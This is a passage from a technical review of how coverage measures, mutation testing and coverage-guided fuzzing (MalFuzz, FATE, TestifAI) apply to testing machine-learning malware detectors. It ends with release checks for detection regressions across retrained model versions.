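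Full boundary coverage requires the tests to push every neuron's output both below the lowest value and above the highest value it reached on the training files, which is often impossible. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever its input is negative and never outputs less than zero. If it output zero on any training file, no test can go lower. Boundary coverage also doesn't measure how the model handles ordinary files, and a tester might raise it with nonsense inputs that no one would send.

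Ma and colleagues also counted the neurons that were among the k most active in their layer for at least one input. If the four neurons in the example form one layer and k is 1, the most active are neuron 1 for file A, neuron 3 for file B and neuron 4 for file C. Neuron 2 is never the most active, so coverage is 75%. Full coverage would mean that every neuron had been in the top k at least once, though perhaps always with the same other neurons.

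A related measure counts the different patterns of top neurons across all layers. On ResNet-50, the 5,000 ordinary images produced 4,999 patterns, so counting patterns was almost the same as counting images.

### Distance from known activations

A tester can treat the outputs of all a model's neurons as a single point, rather than examining each neuron separately, and measure how far it lies from the points the training data produced. Kim (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, calls this difference surprise and argues that a good test should be surprising, but not excessively so. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to calculate it. One estimates how likely the model is to have seen a similar input in training, and the other measures how far the test's neuron outputs are from those for the training data.

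For a simplified version of the distance method, suppose the training data contained a single file, with outputs 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The straight-line distance from those outputs is 0.14 for file A, 0.86 for file B and 1.07 for file C. The greatest possible distance between two lists of four outputs from 0 to 1 is 2. If the tester divides the range from 0 to 2 into four equal buckets, the three files fall into the first three buckets, one in each, so surprise coverage is 75%.

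Kim reports that retraining on inputs chosen by their surprise improved accuracy against adversarial examples by 77.5% in the best case. This result concerns the inputs' value for training, so it does not show that filling more buckets exposes more errors.

Full surprise coverage means that the suite has at least one test at every level of surprise, up to a limit the tester chooses. Inputs more surprising than that aren't counted. Surprise is measured here as distance from the training data, which doesn't show how an input differs from that data. A new kind of ransomware and a damaged installer could both lie 0.9 from the nearest training file, and testing either one would cover that level even if the other were never tested.

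TensorFuzz, a fuzzing tool for neural networks, counts a new test as additional coverage only if its distance from the nearest earlier test exceeds a threshold. In the example, files A and B are 1.00 apart, A and C are 1.15 apart, and B and C are 0.93 apart. All three files count with a threshold of 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.95 only A and B count, because C is too close to B.

As Guo and colleagues note, this kind of count has no upper limit, so testers cannot aim for 100%. They can watch for the count to stop rising, but that may happen either because the model has little new behaviour left to find or because the generator keeps producing the same kinds of file.

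### Coverage for decision trees

Many detectors, including the original PDFRate, combine decision trees and have no neurons. In each tree, a file passes through a series of yes-or-no conditions and ends at one leaf, which holds a vote or a number. The detector adds up the results from all its trees.

In a tree ensemble, the obvious equivalent of neuron coverage is the share of leaves that at least one test reaches. It needs no threshold, because a file either reaches a leaf or does not. Full leaf coverage can still miss important combinations of leaves. Suppose one tree checks whether a PDF has any fonts and another checks whether it has more than three. A PDF with no fonts and a PDF with five reach all four leaves between them, but neither test covers a PDF with two fonts, which passes the first check and fails the second. Since the verdict depends on the sum of the leaf values, the model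 may misclassify that PDF even if it classified the other two correctly.

Counting combinations of leaves would catch this gap, but some combinations are impossible. For example, a PDF cannot have both zero fonts and more than three. An ensemble of 100 trees with 50 leaves each has 5,000 leaves and 50¹⁰⁰ combinations, including the impossible ones. Counting only pairs of leaves from different trees reduces this to about 12.4 million, but the tester would still have to work out which pairs a real file could reach.

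Training algorithms normally create a leaf in a decision tree only where some training files fall, so the training set reaches every leaf and measuring its coverage is uninformative. Coverage by held-out files is more useful because it shows which leaves contribute to verdicts but haven't been checked on new data. A developer could list these leaves with the number of training files that fall into each.

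### Combinations of input features

A tester who sees only a product's verdicts cannot compute any of these measures. Of the criteria Guo and colleagues catalogue, 12.7% need no access to the model's internals, and researchers have tried most of those on images.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, count combinations of features in the inputs. Their method has four steps:

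1. A filter compares each test with the training data and discards unrealistic inputs.
2. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress inputs and rebuild them, turns each remaining test into a short list of numbers called latent features. Some may correspond to something recognisable, such as the size of a shape, but they need not.
3. The method drops latent features that hardly vary and cuts the range of each of the others into intervals.
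4. It counts the combinations of intervals that occur in the tests and divides by the number that realistic inputs could contain.

In the paper's example, the test suite has four pictures, and the filter discards one that is entirely black. Each of the five latent features is divided into four intervals, making 20 in total. The remaining three pictures cover 11 of these, or 55%. Adding two pictures built to contain the nine missing intervals would bring coverage to 100%.

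The main experiments count combinations of intervals from three latent features at a time. There are ten ways to choose three features from five, and each choice gives 10³ combinations because every feature has ten intervals, for a total of 10,000. One picture covers ten of these, one for each choice of three features, so a tester needs at least 1,000 pictures to cover them all.

Dola and colleagues used a dataset of simple shapes with known features to check whether the measure rises with the variety of tests or just with their number. In one comparison, adding about 12,300 images with a new size raised median coverage from 60.6% to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 images with sizes already present raised it only to 63.2%. The smaller but more varied addition gave the larger increase in 585 of 750 comparisons. The advantage disappeared for rotation, probably because a square looks the same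 after a quarter turn. Coverage also rose with the number of errors found, but each test suite in that experiment included all of the previous one, so neither could fall.

The filter takes most of the computing time. For 10,000 small colour images, the whole calculation took 11,047 seconds, or about three hours, and a faster filter cut this to 893 seconds. The result also depends on the autoencoder. For the same set of clothing images, different autoencoders kept between 4 and 15 latent features, so 100% coverage with one is not equivalent to 100% with another. In some cases 100% is impossible, because a feature that varies only slightly leaves its outer intervals empty.

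With full coverage, the tests would contain every combination of the chosen size that the method treats as realistic. Larger combinations would remain untested, as would any input property the autoencoder did not learn. The method does not use the internals of the model under test, so a developer could apply it to a decision-tree ensemble, but Dola and colleagues tested it only on images.

Discarding unrealistic inputs makes sense for photographs, because a camera will never produce most of them, but it is riskier for malware. Like the drift-detection software that He and colleagues studied, the filter might flag altered malware as unusual and remove it from the coverage count, even if the malware still works and an attacker could send it. For a malware detector, running a file is a better way to check whether it belongs in the test suite than comparing it with past files.

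### Planting defects in the model

A tester can also judge a test suite by mutation testing, which means putting deliberate defects into copies of the model and checking whether the tests reveal them. Each defective copy is called a mutant, and the tests "kill" it if it performs clearly worse on them than the original model. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

For example, swapping the signs of the two weights in the very small detector described earlier creates a mutant. A single malicious, unsigned program that requests many suspicious functions could kill this mutant, because the swap would lower the program's score from clearly malicious to clearly benign.

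Other mutants could imitate faults that security teams worry about. For example, a developer might remove one malware family from the training data and retrain the model. If the test suite contains no files from that family, the mutant may do as well as the original on the tests and survive. The developer then knows which files the suite lacks. If the tests kill eight of ten such mutants, the mutation score is 80%.

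*Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) describes DeepMutation, which provides a set of standard ways to make mutants of a neural network. According to Dola and colleagues, the later tool DeepCrime should give more realistic mutants because it bases them on an analysis of faults developers introduce when building such models. DeepCrime also allows for chance in training. Two training runs on the same data can produce slightly different models, so one changed verdict is weak evidence that a test has revealed a defect.

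DeepCrime can identify weak test suites, but making and training the mutants takes a lot of computing. Dola and colleagues used it on two sets of small greyscale images but found that it took too much computing to use on the small colour ones. They also found that their own measure requires much more varied inputs than mutation testing does, and they recommend using the two together.

A mutation score of 100% means that the tests revealed every planted defect. It does not cover defects that nobody thought to plant. It also does not cover errors the original model already makes, because the mutants are compared with the original. If the original and all the mutants miss the same spyware, the tests can still score 100%.

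### Combinations of changes

A detector may withstand two kinds of change separately but fail when an input has both. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tests the simpler combinations and predicts the results of the others.

In TestifAI, the user chooses several kinds of change, such as blur, brightness and zoom for images, and sets levels of severity for each. For every combination of levels, robustness is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Three kinds of change with six levels each, including no change, give 6³ = 216 combinations. One leaves the input unchanged, 15 involve one kind of change, 75 involve two and 125 involve all three. TestifAI runs the 91 combinations with at most two kinds of change and trains a random forest on the results to predict robustness for the other 125.

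If the changes acted independently, a model's robustness under all of them would be the product of its robustness under each. For example, a model with robustness of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three separate changes would have a robustness of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under all three. The random forest can also learn from pairs of changes that do more or less damage together than multiplication predicts.

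On four image tasks and one language task, TestifAI estimated overall robustness with an error of less than 7%, using 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model. More than 90% of the individual estimates were within 0.1 of the true value, but that figure includes the combinations the random forest had trained on. TestifAI had not run any combinations in which all three changes were at level 3 or above, and for these the error in average robustness reached 0.109 on one task. A security tester would care most about these combinations, because attackers look for the worst case.

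TestifAI does not report a coverage percentage. Full coverage would mean a result for every combination of changes on the user's list, but with three changes, 58% of those results would be predictions. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions may be wrong if a failure depends on three changes acting together, and they suggest also running some combinations of three changes. Kinds of change that the user did not list would remain untested.

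A malware tester could try the same approach with edits to files. Some edits, such as adding inert content to a program, can be made at several levels, while others, such as re-signing an app, are either made or not. But two edits that are safe separately might break a program together, so the tester would have to check that the program still works after each combination.

### What a security-specific measure could count

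A security team would probably first want to know which attacks its tests include. Suppose it lists 20 malware families, 5 file types and 12 months in which files first appeared. These give 1,200 combinations, but many will be impossible because most families use only one or two file types. If the team counts pairs, such as a family with a month, there are at most 100 + 240 + 60 = 400. Each file covers three pairs, but only one of them is a family with a month, so covering all 240 pairs of that kind takes at least 240 files.

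One file can fill a cell in such a grid, but it is poor evidence that the detector works well on files in that cell. If a detector catches all of ten randomly chosen files, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 files and no misses, the limit falls to about 1%. The team should report the number of files and the detection rate for each cell, as well as the share of cells filled.

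The grid could also include the kind of edit that produced each file. It would then show if a suite of a million generated files, all made by adding content, had never tested changes to the harmful part. Benign files need their own categories, such as installers, remote-control tools and obfuscated programs, because otherwise the measure leaves out false positives.

An empty cell is easier to act on than an inactive neuron because the team can see from it what to collect, such as malicious spreadsheets from March. The grid also works for any type of model and stays the same when the developers retrain the model.

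Its weakness is that people have to choose the categories. A suite would reach full coverage once it had enough files in every possible cell on the list, even if it missed families that no one has identified or differences within a family that the categories ignore. Neuron-based measures do not depend on such a list, so they might reveal variety the team had not thought to count, provided that differences in neuron outputs correspond to differences that matter for the verdict.

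## Whether higher coverage finds more errors

Raising coverage costs computing time and analysts' attention, which is worthwhile only if it uncovers errors that a simpler search would miss. Guo and colleagues describe the assumption behind the approach: the more of a model's behaviour the tests explore, the likelier they are to find errors. The assumption rests on four premises:

1. Errors lie in behaviour that the existing tests have not exercised.
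2. The coverage criterion measures that behaviour.
3. Inputs that raise coverage are valid.
4. The errors they expose matter when the detector is in use.

All four premises are reasonable for ordinary code but harder to defend for learned models. In ordinary code, a line that has never run can hide a bug, a coverage tool records whether that line has run, and a crash is always a failure. Even so, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, cite research on conventional programs in which code coverage did not strongly correlate with how well a test suite worked.

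### Errors in behaviour the tests have already reached

The PDF detectors that Pei and colleagues built still made errors on test files that activated every neuron. Neuron coverage could not rise any further, so a tester could not have used it to find more errors. Coverage could still rise in their three digit-reading networks, where Pei and colleagues report that a test set of 10,000 images activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. A finding that higher neuron coverage helps testers find errors in digit-reading networks may therefore be irrelevant to those PDF detectors.

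Finer criteria leave more room for improvement, but higher coverage under them may not be what finds the errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short paper with preliminary experiments, reports that adversarial examples turn up throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural samples are very sparse there. It concludes that the errors credited to high coverage were more likely found by the search for adversarial inputs. A tool that searches for both misclassified inputs and new regions will report more errors and more coverage, even if the extra coverage did not help find the errors.

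Malware adds another difficulty, because attackers try to make it resemble harmless software. Suppose an altered malicious program has the same feature list as a benign file already in the test suite. Every neuron gives the same output for both, so the program does not increase any coverage measure based on neuron outputs. Yet it is the false negative the tester wants to find. A coverage-guided tool might record the error, but it would not keep the file as a starting point for finding more errors.

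The premise is more convincing if "behaviour" means combinations of features. PDFRate missed malicious PDFs with fonts because its training data contained few of them, and a tester who had noticed the gap could have found the error. But a coverage criterion helps only if it shows that this combination is missing, and a criterion that counts neurons separately may not show it.

### What a rising score measures

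The original case for neuron coverage is based on the idea that each neuron detects one particular feature. Harel-Canada and colleagues object that neurons in a layer work together and that many respond to a mixture of unrelated things. They show a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars. With a picture of a cat, that neuron would count as covered, even though the test hasn't checked how the network uses it on cars.

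Neuron coverage also ignores combinations of neurons, which matters more when a tool's only goal is to raise coverage. If one neuron in a driving network responds to vehicles and another to stop signs, a single image with both objects covers both neurons. Testing either object without the other then adds no coverage of these neurons.

Yuan and colleagues introduced Neural Coverage (NLC) in 2023 to measure how widely the neuron outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), shows that adding tests can lower this score. If two inputs make a neuron output 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs that produce 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the suite still contains the original two.

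Yuan and colleagues avoided such falls by ignoring any input that would lower the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case, so the score reflected very little of the rest of the network. Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped devise a rival measure called surprise adequacy, but readers can check the arithmetic.

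It is also hard to show that a higher coverage score means more varied tests, because variety has no single definition. Yuan and colleagues assumed that 10,000 real photographs were more diverse than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs, and judged coverage criteria by whether they scored the real photographs higher. Kim and colleagues used a different measure of diversity, the number of image clusters a test suite reaches. Forty well-chosen images were enough to reach all 40 clusters in a standard test set of 10,000.

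### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested what happens when a generator tries to raise neuron coverage. They made 2,095 test suites for eight networks that read digits, classify small photographs or steer a car. Each suite started as 100 images, split equally among the classes. Two standard attacks then altered the images to make the network err, and an extra term in the calculation rewarded changes that spread activity across more neurons. Varying the weight on that term changed the coverage while keeping the suites the same size, since a larger suite will usually have both more coverage and more errors.

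The team calculated 64 correlations for each of three outcomes and counted a correlation as strong if it was at least 0.7.

| Outcome | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images misclassified | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The attacks succeeded on 65% of images on average when coverage had no weight, and on 35% when it had the highest weight. The method itself causes some of this decline, since a search with two goals has less freedom to pursue either. The experiment is therefore good evidence against making neuron coverage a generator's goal, but weaker evidence about test suites that have high coverage for some other reason, such as a wider choice of seeds.

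To check whether their own generator explained their results, Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined suites from DeepXplore and DeepTest, a tool for testing self-driving cars. Coverage had no strong positive correlation with any of the three outcomes in DeepXplore's suites, and only with the spread of predictions in DeepTest's. Many of DeepTest's generated driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles as the correct answers. A blank image doesn't show where to steer, so a "wrong" angle on one is not an error in the network.

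In one digit network, images of eights tended to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the easiest way to activate more neurons was to make other digits look like eights to the network. This made the predicted classes uneven. After the team altered 300 images, 30 of each digit, until coverage was about 40% higher, the network labelled 45% of them as eights.

A malware detector has only two classes, so a similar imbalance could determine which kind of error a tool finds. If benign files activate more neurons, raising coverage would push malicious files towards a benign verdict and produce false negatives. The opposite imbalance would mostly produce false positives. A team can check for an imbalance before testing by comparing the coverage of equal numbers of benign and malicious files.

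The results on naturalness apply less directly to malware, where a strange-looking file is a valid test as long as it still does harm. Coverage guidance could still make invalid files more common, because the tool keeps editing files it has already edited. If each edit leaves a program working 98% of the time, and the failures are independent, a program with five edits works only about 90% of the time.

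Other studies of neural networks have reached similar conclusions about errors and robustness. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding in its title. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues generated new inputs with DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer, retrained models on them, and compared coverage with model quality before and after. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that model quality did not rise with coverage and that DeepHunter was less effective than PGD, the standard gradient attack.

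### Whether the errors matter

Most of these experiments count an adversarial example as an error. Kim and colleagues note that research on coverage has done little or nothing to evaluate other faults, such as ordinary inputs that a model gets wrong or mistakes in how developers set up its training. Tiny malicious changes to pixels may be a remote concern for an image classifier, but a malware detector is more likely to face altered inputs in everyday use because attackers do modify their files. Ordinary errors matter too, since a detector can also miss a new malware family that nobody altered to evade it.

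A count of misclassified inputs can also undervalue useful tests. Kim and colleagues made slightly altered copies of test images, keeping only changes that did not alter the network's predictions, so the copies exposed no new errors. They then made 101 faulty versions of the network with the mutation tool DeepCrime. The original images revealed 44 of the faulty versions, and the altered copies revealed 46. The difference is too small to show that the copies were better, but inputs that cause no error now can help catch a fault in a later version.

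This makes it harder to say what coverage should predict. A suite full of adversarial inputs may find many errors but cover little ordinary behaviour, and Kim and colleagues argue that a good suite needs both. The developer of a detector would want evidence that the extra inputs reveal working malware the product would otherwise miss, or harmless programs it would wrongly block, and none of the image studies can provide that evidence.

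### MalFuzz

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *MalFuzz*, did test coverage guidance on malware detectors. Their tool borrows its method from conventional fuzzers such as AFL, which keep an altered input if it makes a program do something new and then alter it again. To apply this to a neural network, MalFuzz repeats four steps:

1. It picks a malicious file from a pool of seeds and makes one kind of edit.
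2. It gives the edited file to the detector and saves it as an error if the verdict is benign.
3. It joins the outputs of the network's first and last layers into one list of numbers, which stands for the model's state.
4. It applies TensorFuzz's distance rule to this list. If the state counts as new, the edited file joins the pool.

The tool stops when it has altered every seed a set number of times or reached a limit on the number of rounds.

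TensorFuzz used only the last layer to measure coverage. Liu and colleagues considered this inadequate because the last layer can be tiny, with only two neurons in MalConv, one of the detectors they tested. They added the first layer because it responds most directly to the input.

However, the joined list may not give the two layers equal influence. If 100 neurons in the first layer each change by 0.1, they add as much to the distance as one neuron in the last layer changing by 1.0. The paper describes no rescaling to correct for this. A file could therefore count as new mainly because it contains different bytes, even if the detector's decision barely changed.

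When choosing seeds, MalFuzz first takes files that have just produced a new state. If there are none, it favours small files, giving those under 100 kilobytes a 37.5% chance of selection as a group and those over 2 megabytes a 6.25% chance. Small files are quicker to analyse and edit. They also suit detectors such as MalConv, which reads only the first 2 million bytes of a file, because more of the added content falls within that limit.

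All six kinds of edit are meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Some add material that the program never uses, and others blank out information it can run without. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these edits cannot affect more advanced features, such as the order in which a program's instructions can run.

The team trained three detectors on 24,000 files, half of them malicious. MalConv and Convnet take a program's raw bytes as input, while CNN 2-d takes the program as a greyscale image. Their accuracies on other files were 97%, 90% and 92%, respectively. The seeds were 500 malicious files that all three detectors labelled correctly.

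Liu and colleagues compared MalFuzz with two other tools. One was a version of TensorFuzz that they had modified to accept programs, which it altered at random. The other was MAB-malware, which uses trial and error to learn which edits get a file past a detector. They also ran MalFuzz with random seed selection. The table shows how many altered files each detector labelled benign within 30 minutes.

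| Detector | Modified TensorFuzz | MAB-malware | MalFuzz, random seeds | MalFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convnet | 44 | 427 | 385 | 829 |
| MalConv | 412 | 500 | 561 | 924 |
| CNN 2-d | 328 | 500 | 1,342 | 2,624 |

The comparison with MAB-malware is misleading because MAB-malware stops after one success for each of the 500 seeds, so its total can't exceed 500. After ten minutes, MAB-malware was well ahead on Convnet (420 files to 213) and MalConv (491 to 233), while MalFuzz led only on CNN 2-d (550 to 499). MalFuzz can alter the same seed up to 50 times, and the paper does not report how many of the seeds produced its errors, so its 829 errors on Convnet may involve fewer different malware samples than MAB-malware's 427.

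The evidence for better edits is much clearer. The team ran original and altered files in a sandbox and compared their calls to the operating system. Of the 996 files that MalFuzz produced in the first ten minutes, 925 (92.9%) kept their function. Random changes preserved function in only 31 of 362 files (about 8.56%), while MAB-malware preserved it in 96%. If those rates held for the full half hour, about 858 of MalFuzz's 924 apparent false negatives on MalConv would be working programs, compared with about 35 of TensorFuzz's 412.

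Seed selection also made a large difference. On Convnet, MalFuzz found 385 errors with random selection and 829 with its own rules. TensorFuzz found only 44. The difference between 44 and 385 probably comes mostly from the edits, although the two tools also define a model's state differently.

No run isolates the effect of coverage. With random seed selection, MalFuzz still added files to the pool when they produced new states. Its usual selection rules favor both those files and small files, but only the first preference depends on coverage. Either preference could account for the improvement. The full tool also found more new states than the random version, 211 against 73 on Convnet. (The paper's text says 153 instead of 73, but the 189% improvement it reports fits only 73.) The higher count does not show that finding new states leads to finding errors, because a tool that processes more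 files per minute will tend to find more of both.

The error counts are also unstable. Each is an average of three runs, and TensorFuzz averaged 657 errors on MalConv after 20 minutes but 412 after 30. The total number of errors found cannot fall during a run, so the drop reflects variation between runs.

### FATE

In *FATE*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, Bilstra (2021) built a fuzzer for decision-tree ensembles and ran it with and without coverage guidance, a comparison the MalFuzz experiment lacks. FATE translates each branch of a tree into a branch of program code, so a conventional fuzzer can measure how much of the model its inputs have reached.

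FATE starts with a feature list that the model labels correctly and looks for a similar list that gets a different label. Bilstra judged each result by the largest change to any one feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, where smaller was better. The program also contains an objective function, code that checks how close an input is to this goal. That code takes different branches at different levels of progress, so measuring its coverage rewards inputs for getting closer to the goal rather than for exploring the model.

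The table shows the average change for eight datasets, with 50 starting inputs from each. The averages exclude inputs for which the search failed.

| Code whose coverage guided the fuzzer | Early version | Version with better edits |
|---|---|---|
| Trees and objective function | 0.309 | 0.161 |
| Trees only | 0.319 | 0.169 |
| Objective function only | 0.279 | 0.108 |
| None | 0.221 | 0.169 |

The early version of the fuzzer made the smallest changes when it had no coverage guidance. With better edits, guidance from the trees alone gave the same average as no guidance. Guidance by the objective function, which measures progress towards an error, gave the clear improvement. Bilstra suggests that coverage of the trees made the fuzzer waste time on inputs that reached new branches but were far from the starting point. On one dataset, a configuration that reached more of the code produced worse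 results than one that reached less.

Coverage has one advantage that the averages don't show. On a set of clothing images, the early version found a misclassified input for about 45 of the 50 starting images with full guidance, but only about 32 with none. Exploring more branches helped the fuzzer find an error at all, even though the changes were larger. Once the edits improved, both settings succeeded on nearly all 50.

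Bilstra then replaced the fuzzer with a simple evolutionary search, which repeatedly altered the best input found so far and produced smaller changes than the fuzzer. On a diabetes dataset, the search also did better than the LT-attack, the leading specialised method, and with five to ten times as long to run it did so on two other datasets. Its weakness was finding a first error, which it failed to do for about half the inputs on one image task because, unlike the fuzzer, it could not start from examples that the model already labelled differently.

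These results count against using coverage to guide tests of decision trees, but a malware tester may care less than Bilstra does about the size of a change and more about finding any error at all. A large change to a malicious file is acceptable as long as the file still works. FATE also produces feature lists, and none of the eight datasets in the coverage comparison concerns security. Bilstra did test the fuzzer on a web spam dataset, where it needed changes about five to eight times as large as the LT-attack did.

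### Guiding tests by robustness

RobOT, which Wang, Chen and colleagues presented in 2021, measures progress towards an error directly instead of relying on coverage. Liu and colleagues report that its developers considered neuron coverage only weakly related to robustness and replaced it with first-order loss (FOL).

FOL estimates how much worse the model's answer could still get if the input changed further within the permitted limits. The loss is a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and FOL uses its slope with respect to each feature. Suppose a tester may change each of two features by up to 0.1, and the slopes at the original input are 3 and −1. Raising the first feature and lowering the second would increase the loss by about 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4, so FOL is 0.4. If the slopes stay the same after both changes, no permitted change would increase the loss further, and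 FOL is 0. A low value therefore means that the search has found roughly the worst input nearby.

RobOT uses FOL to guide its fuzzing, then retrains the model on the resulting inputs to make it more robust. QuoTe later extends this method to fairness. Unlike neuron coverage, both tools tie the choice of tests to a property the developer wants to improve.

FOL has limits for malware detection because it needs gradients, which decision trees do not provide, and covers only changes within a set distance in feature space. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that retraining a Windows malware detector on feature lists generated with gradients hardly improved its resistance to real altered programs. A developer might therefore raise robustness as measured by FOL without making the product harder to fool. Choosing tests by how much an edit lowers the detector's score while keeping the malware working,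 as EvadeML does, would match real attacks more closely.

### What coverage may still be good for

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against treating neuron coverage as the goal of test generation, but they do not claim that it is useless. Its defenders can accept this warning and still use coverage to diversify tests or find gaps.

*DeepTest* (2017) found that neuron coverage on driving images varied with the steering angle and differed between left and right turns, so it gave a rough indication of whether a test suite contained different situations. Coverage does not necessarily rise with the number of errors, but a tester could use it to discard near-copies before running slower checks.

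The size of the suite may also affect the result. *NPC* (2022) proposes coverage criteria based on paths through a network and tests whether they correlate with an even spread of predictions across the classes. Some correlations were negative for suites of 100 inputs, but with 500 inputs they were strong and positive for every model. Harel-Canada and colleagues used suites of 100, so neuron coverage might have done better on this measure with larger suites. For a malware detector, however, an even spread would be weak evidence of a good test suite, because 250 malicious and 250 benign verdicts are perfectly balanced even if all the malware belongs to one family.

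Coverage-guided tools may also find errors that other tools miss. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* reports that retraining a model with gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-guided testing had found. A team with enough computing time therefore has a reason to use both methods, even if the coverage-guided tool finds fewer errors in total.

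Coverage can also show developers where their tests are sparse. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting it separately for each layer, much as conventional tools report it for each file, instead of as one combined score. They also say that, under any new criterion, adding tests should never lower the score and changing their order should not affect it. These properties would make a report easier to interpret, but developers would still need to find out whether filling the gaps exposes errors.

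Guo and colleagues surveyed 89 papers and list the correlation between structural coverage and testing objectives as an open challenge, along with the need for standardised evaluation. This assessment is modest for a field whose earliest surveyed paper dates from 2017, and it fits the evidence.

Very little of the evidence on whether higher coverage finds more errors comes from security data. Harel-Canada and colleagues, Kim and colleagues and the DeepTest experiments all used images. Pei and colleagues measured coverage on Android and PDF malware detectors, but tested the effect of their neuron-coverage term on images of digits. MalFuzz is the only one of these tools that produced working malware, but its experiment does not isolate the effect of coverage.

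Liu and colleagues could test whether higher coverage finds more errors in three detectors with one more run. They would keep the same edits, preference for small files and time limit, but add altered files to the pool at random instead of when they produce new states. They would then check every apparent false negative in a sandbox and count how many of the original 500 files had led to a confirmed one. If the random version found as many, the state measurements would be unnecessary.

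## Building the tests into the release of a security product

However a security company chooses its test inputs, it has to use the results to decide whether to ship a new version of its detector. It makes this decision often because malware keeps changing. The decision usually covers more than the model, since an update may also contain a new file parser, a different threshold or new rules written by analysts.

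Several companies have described how they check clean files, release updates in stages and roll back bad ones. Tests that use generated malware or measure model coverage come from research tools, and making a release depend on them is still mostly a proposal.

### One retrained detector

Suppose a company has retrained its Windows malware detector and wants to replace version 7 with version 8. A pipeline that used all the methods described so far would start with a store of seed inputs. The store would record each file's identifier, its label, and who assigned the label and when. The store needs its own versions because labels change. If analysts relabel 30 files after the company tested version 7, the company has to test version 7 again on the new labels. Otherwise a difference between the two models' scores may come from the relabelling.

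Generators make altered copies of the seeds and record every edit, so anyone can rebuild a file that caused an error. The pipeline runs each copy and its original in an isolated environment, which should have no route to the company's own network because the files in it are working malware. The pipeline discards copies that no longer do harm, then stores the correct label for each remaining copy with the evidence for it.

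Both versions of the detector label every file, and the pipeline keeps their scores and verdicts. It also records which malware families, file types and kinds of edit the suite covers. This record shows gaps in the suite, but version 8 does not have to reach a set coverage percentage. Files that version 8 gets wrong go into a store of past failures.

Of the testing practices that companies have documented, checks for false positives come closest to being built into the release. CrowdStrike (2022) describes running new models over the stored feature lists of files that are common on its customers' computers. The check does not need the files themselves, so it includes programs that customers have never shared. Analysts examine the detections, and wrongly flagged files go into the next round of training. But the analysts do not see malware that the new model labels benign, because it produces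 no detection.

Genians' *Safe Deployment Practices for Genian Insights E* (2026) describes checking every new antivirus detection pattern against 646,632 known clean programs. If those programs were a random sample of what customers run, a pattern that flagged none of them would very probably have a false-positive rate below 0.0005%. Neither company's account mentions generated malware or model coverage.

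### Lost detections behind a better average

Suppose the test set contains 10,000 malicious files, and the company has set both models' thresholds to give the same false-positive rate.

| | Version 8 catches | Version 8 misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 caught | 9,580 | 120 | 9,700 |
| Version 7 missed | 220 | 80 | 300 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

Version 8 catches 98% of the malware, up from 97%, but it misses 120 files that version 7 caught. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such changes from right to wrong negative flips, and changes from wrong to right positive flips. Each rate is the number of flips divided by the number of files, so

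change in detection rate = positive flip rate − negative flip rate = 2.2% − 1.2% = 1 percentage point.

A model that gained 100 files and lost none would have the same average, and so would one that gained 300 and lost 200.

It also matters which files the new model stops detecting. Suppose 90 of the 120 belong to one family of banking trojans, programs that steal login details for bank accounts, and the test set contains 100 files from that family. Version 7 caught all 100, but version 8 catches only 10. Customers who installed the update would lose most of their protection against that family, even though the update improves average performance.

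Some lost detections are normal when a detector is retrained. In an experiment at the security company FireEye, Krisiloff (2019, *Churning Out Machine Learning Models*) trained a detector on Windows files from January to August 2017, ran it on files from September and October, added its mistakes from those two months to the training data, and retrained it. On files from November and December, accuracy rose from 99.10% to 99.33%, but the new model made 246 errors that the old one had not. The percentages imply about 200,000 test files, so the new model corrected roughly 700 of the old model's errors.

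Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, updated Android malware detectors with three months of new apps at a time. They tested common methods that avoid retraining on all past data. With these methods, a neural network typically went from detecting to missing about 3% of malware at each update on one dataset. For a simpler linear model, the figure reached 6.4%. Retraining on all past data along with the new apps cut the neural network's rate to about 1.2%, but the team considers this impractical for antivirus companies, which receive hundreds of thousands of new samples a day.

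The team then added a training penalty that discourages the new model's outputs from differing from the old model's, especially on files the old model got right. In one case, the negative flip rate for malware fell from 3.40% to 1.19%, and the detection rate fell by less than one percentage point. With another type of network, the flip rate fell from 7.08% to 3.35%, but the detection rate fell from 76.3% to 63.9%. A release rule based only on negative flips would favour the penalised network, although it misses far more malware.

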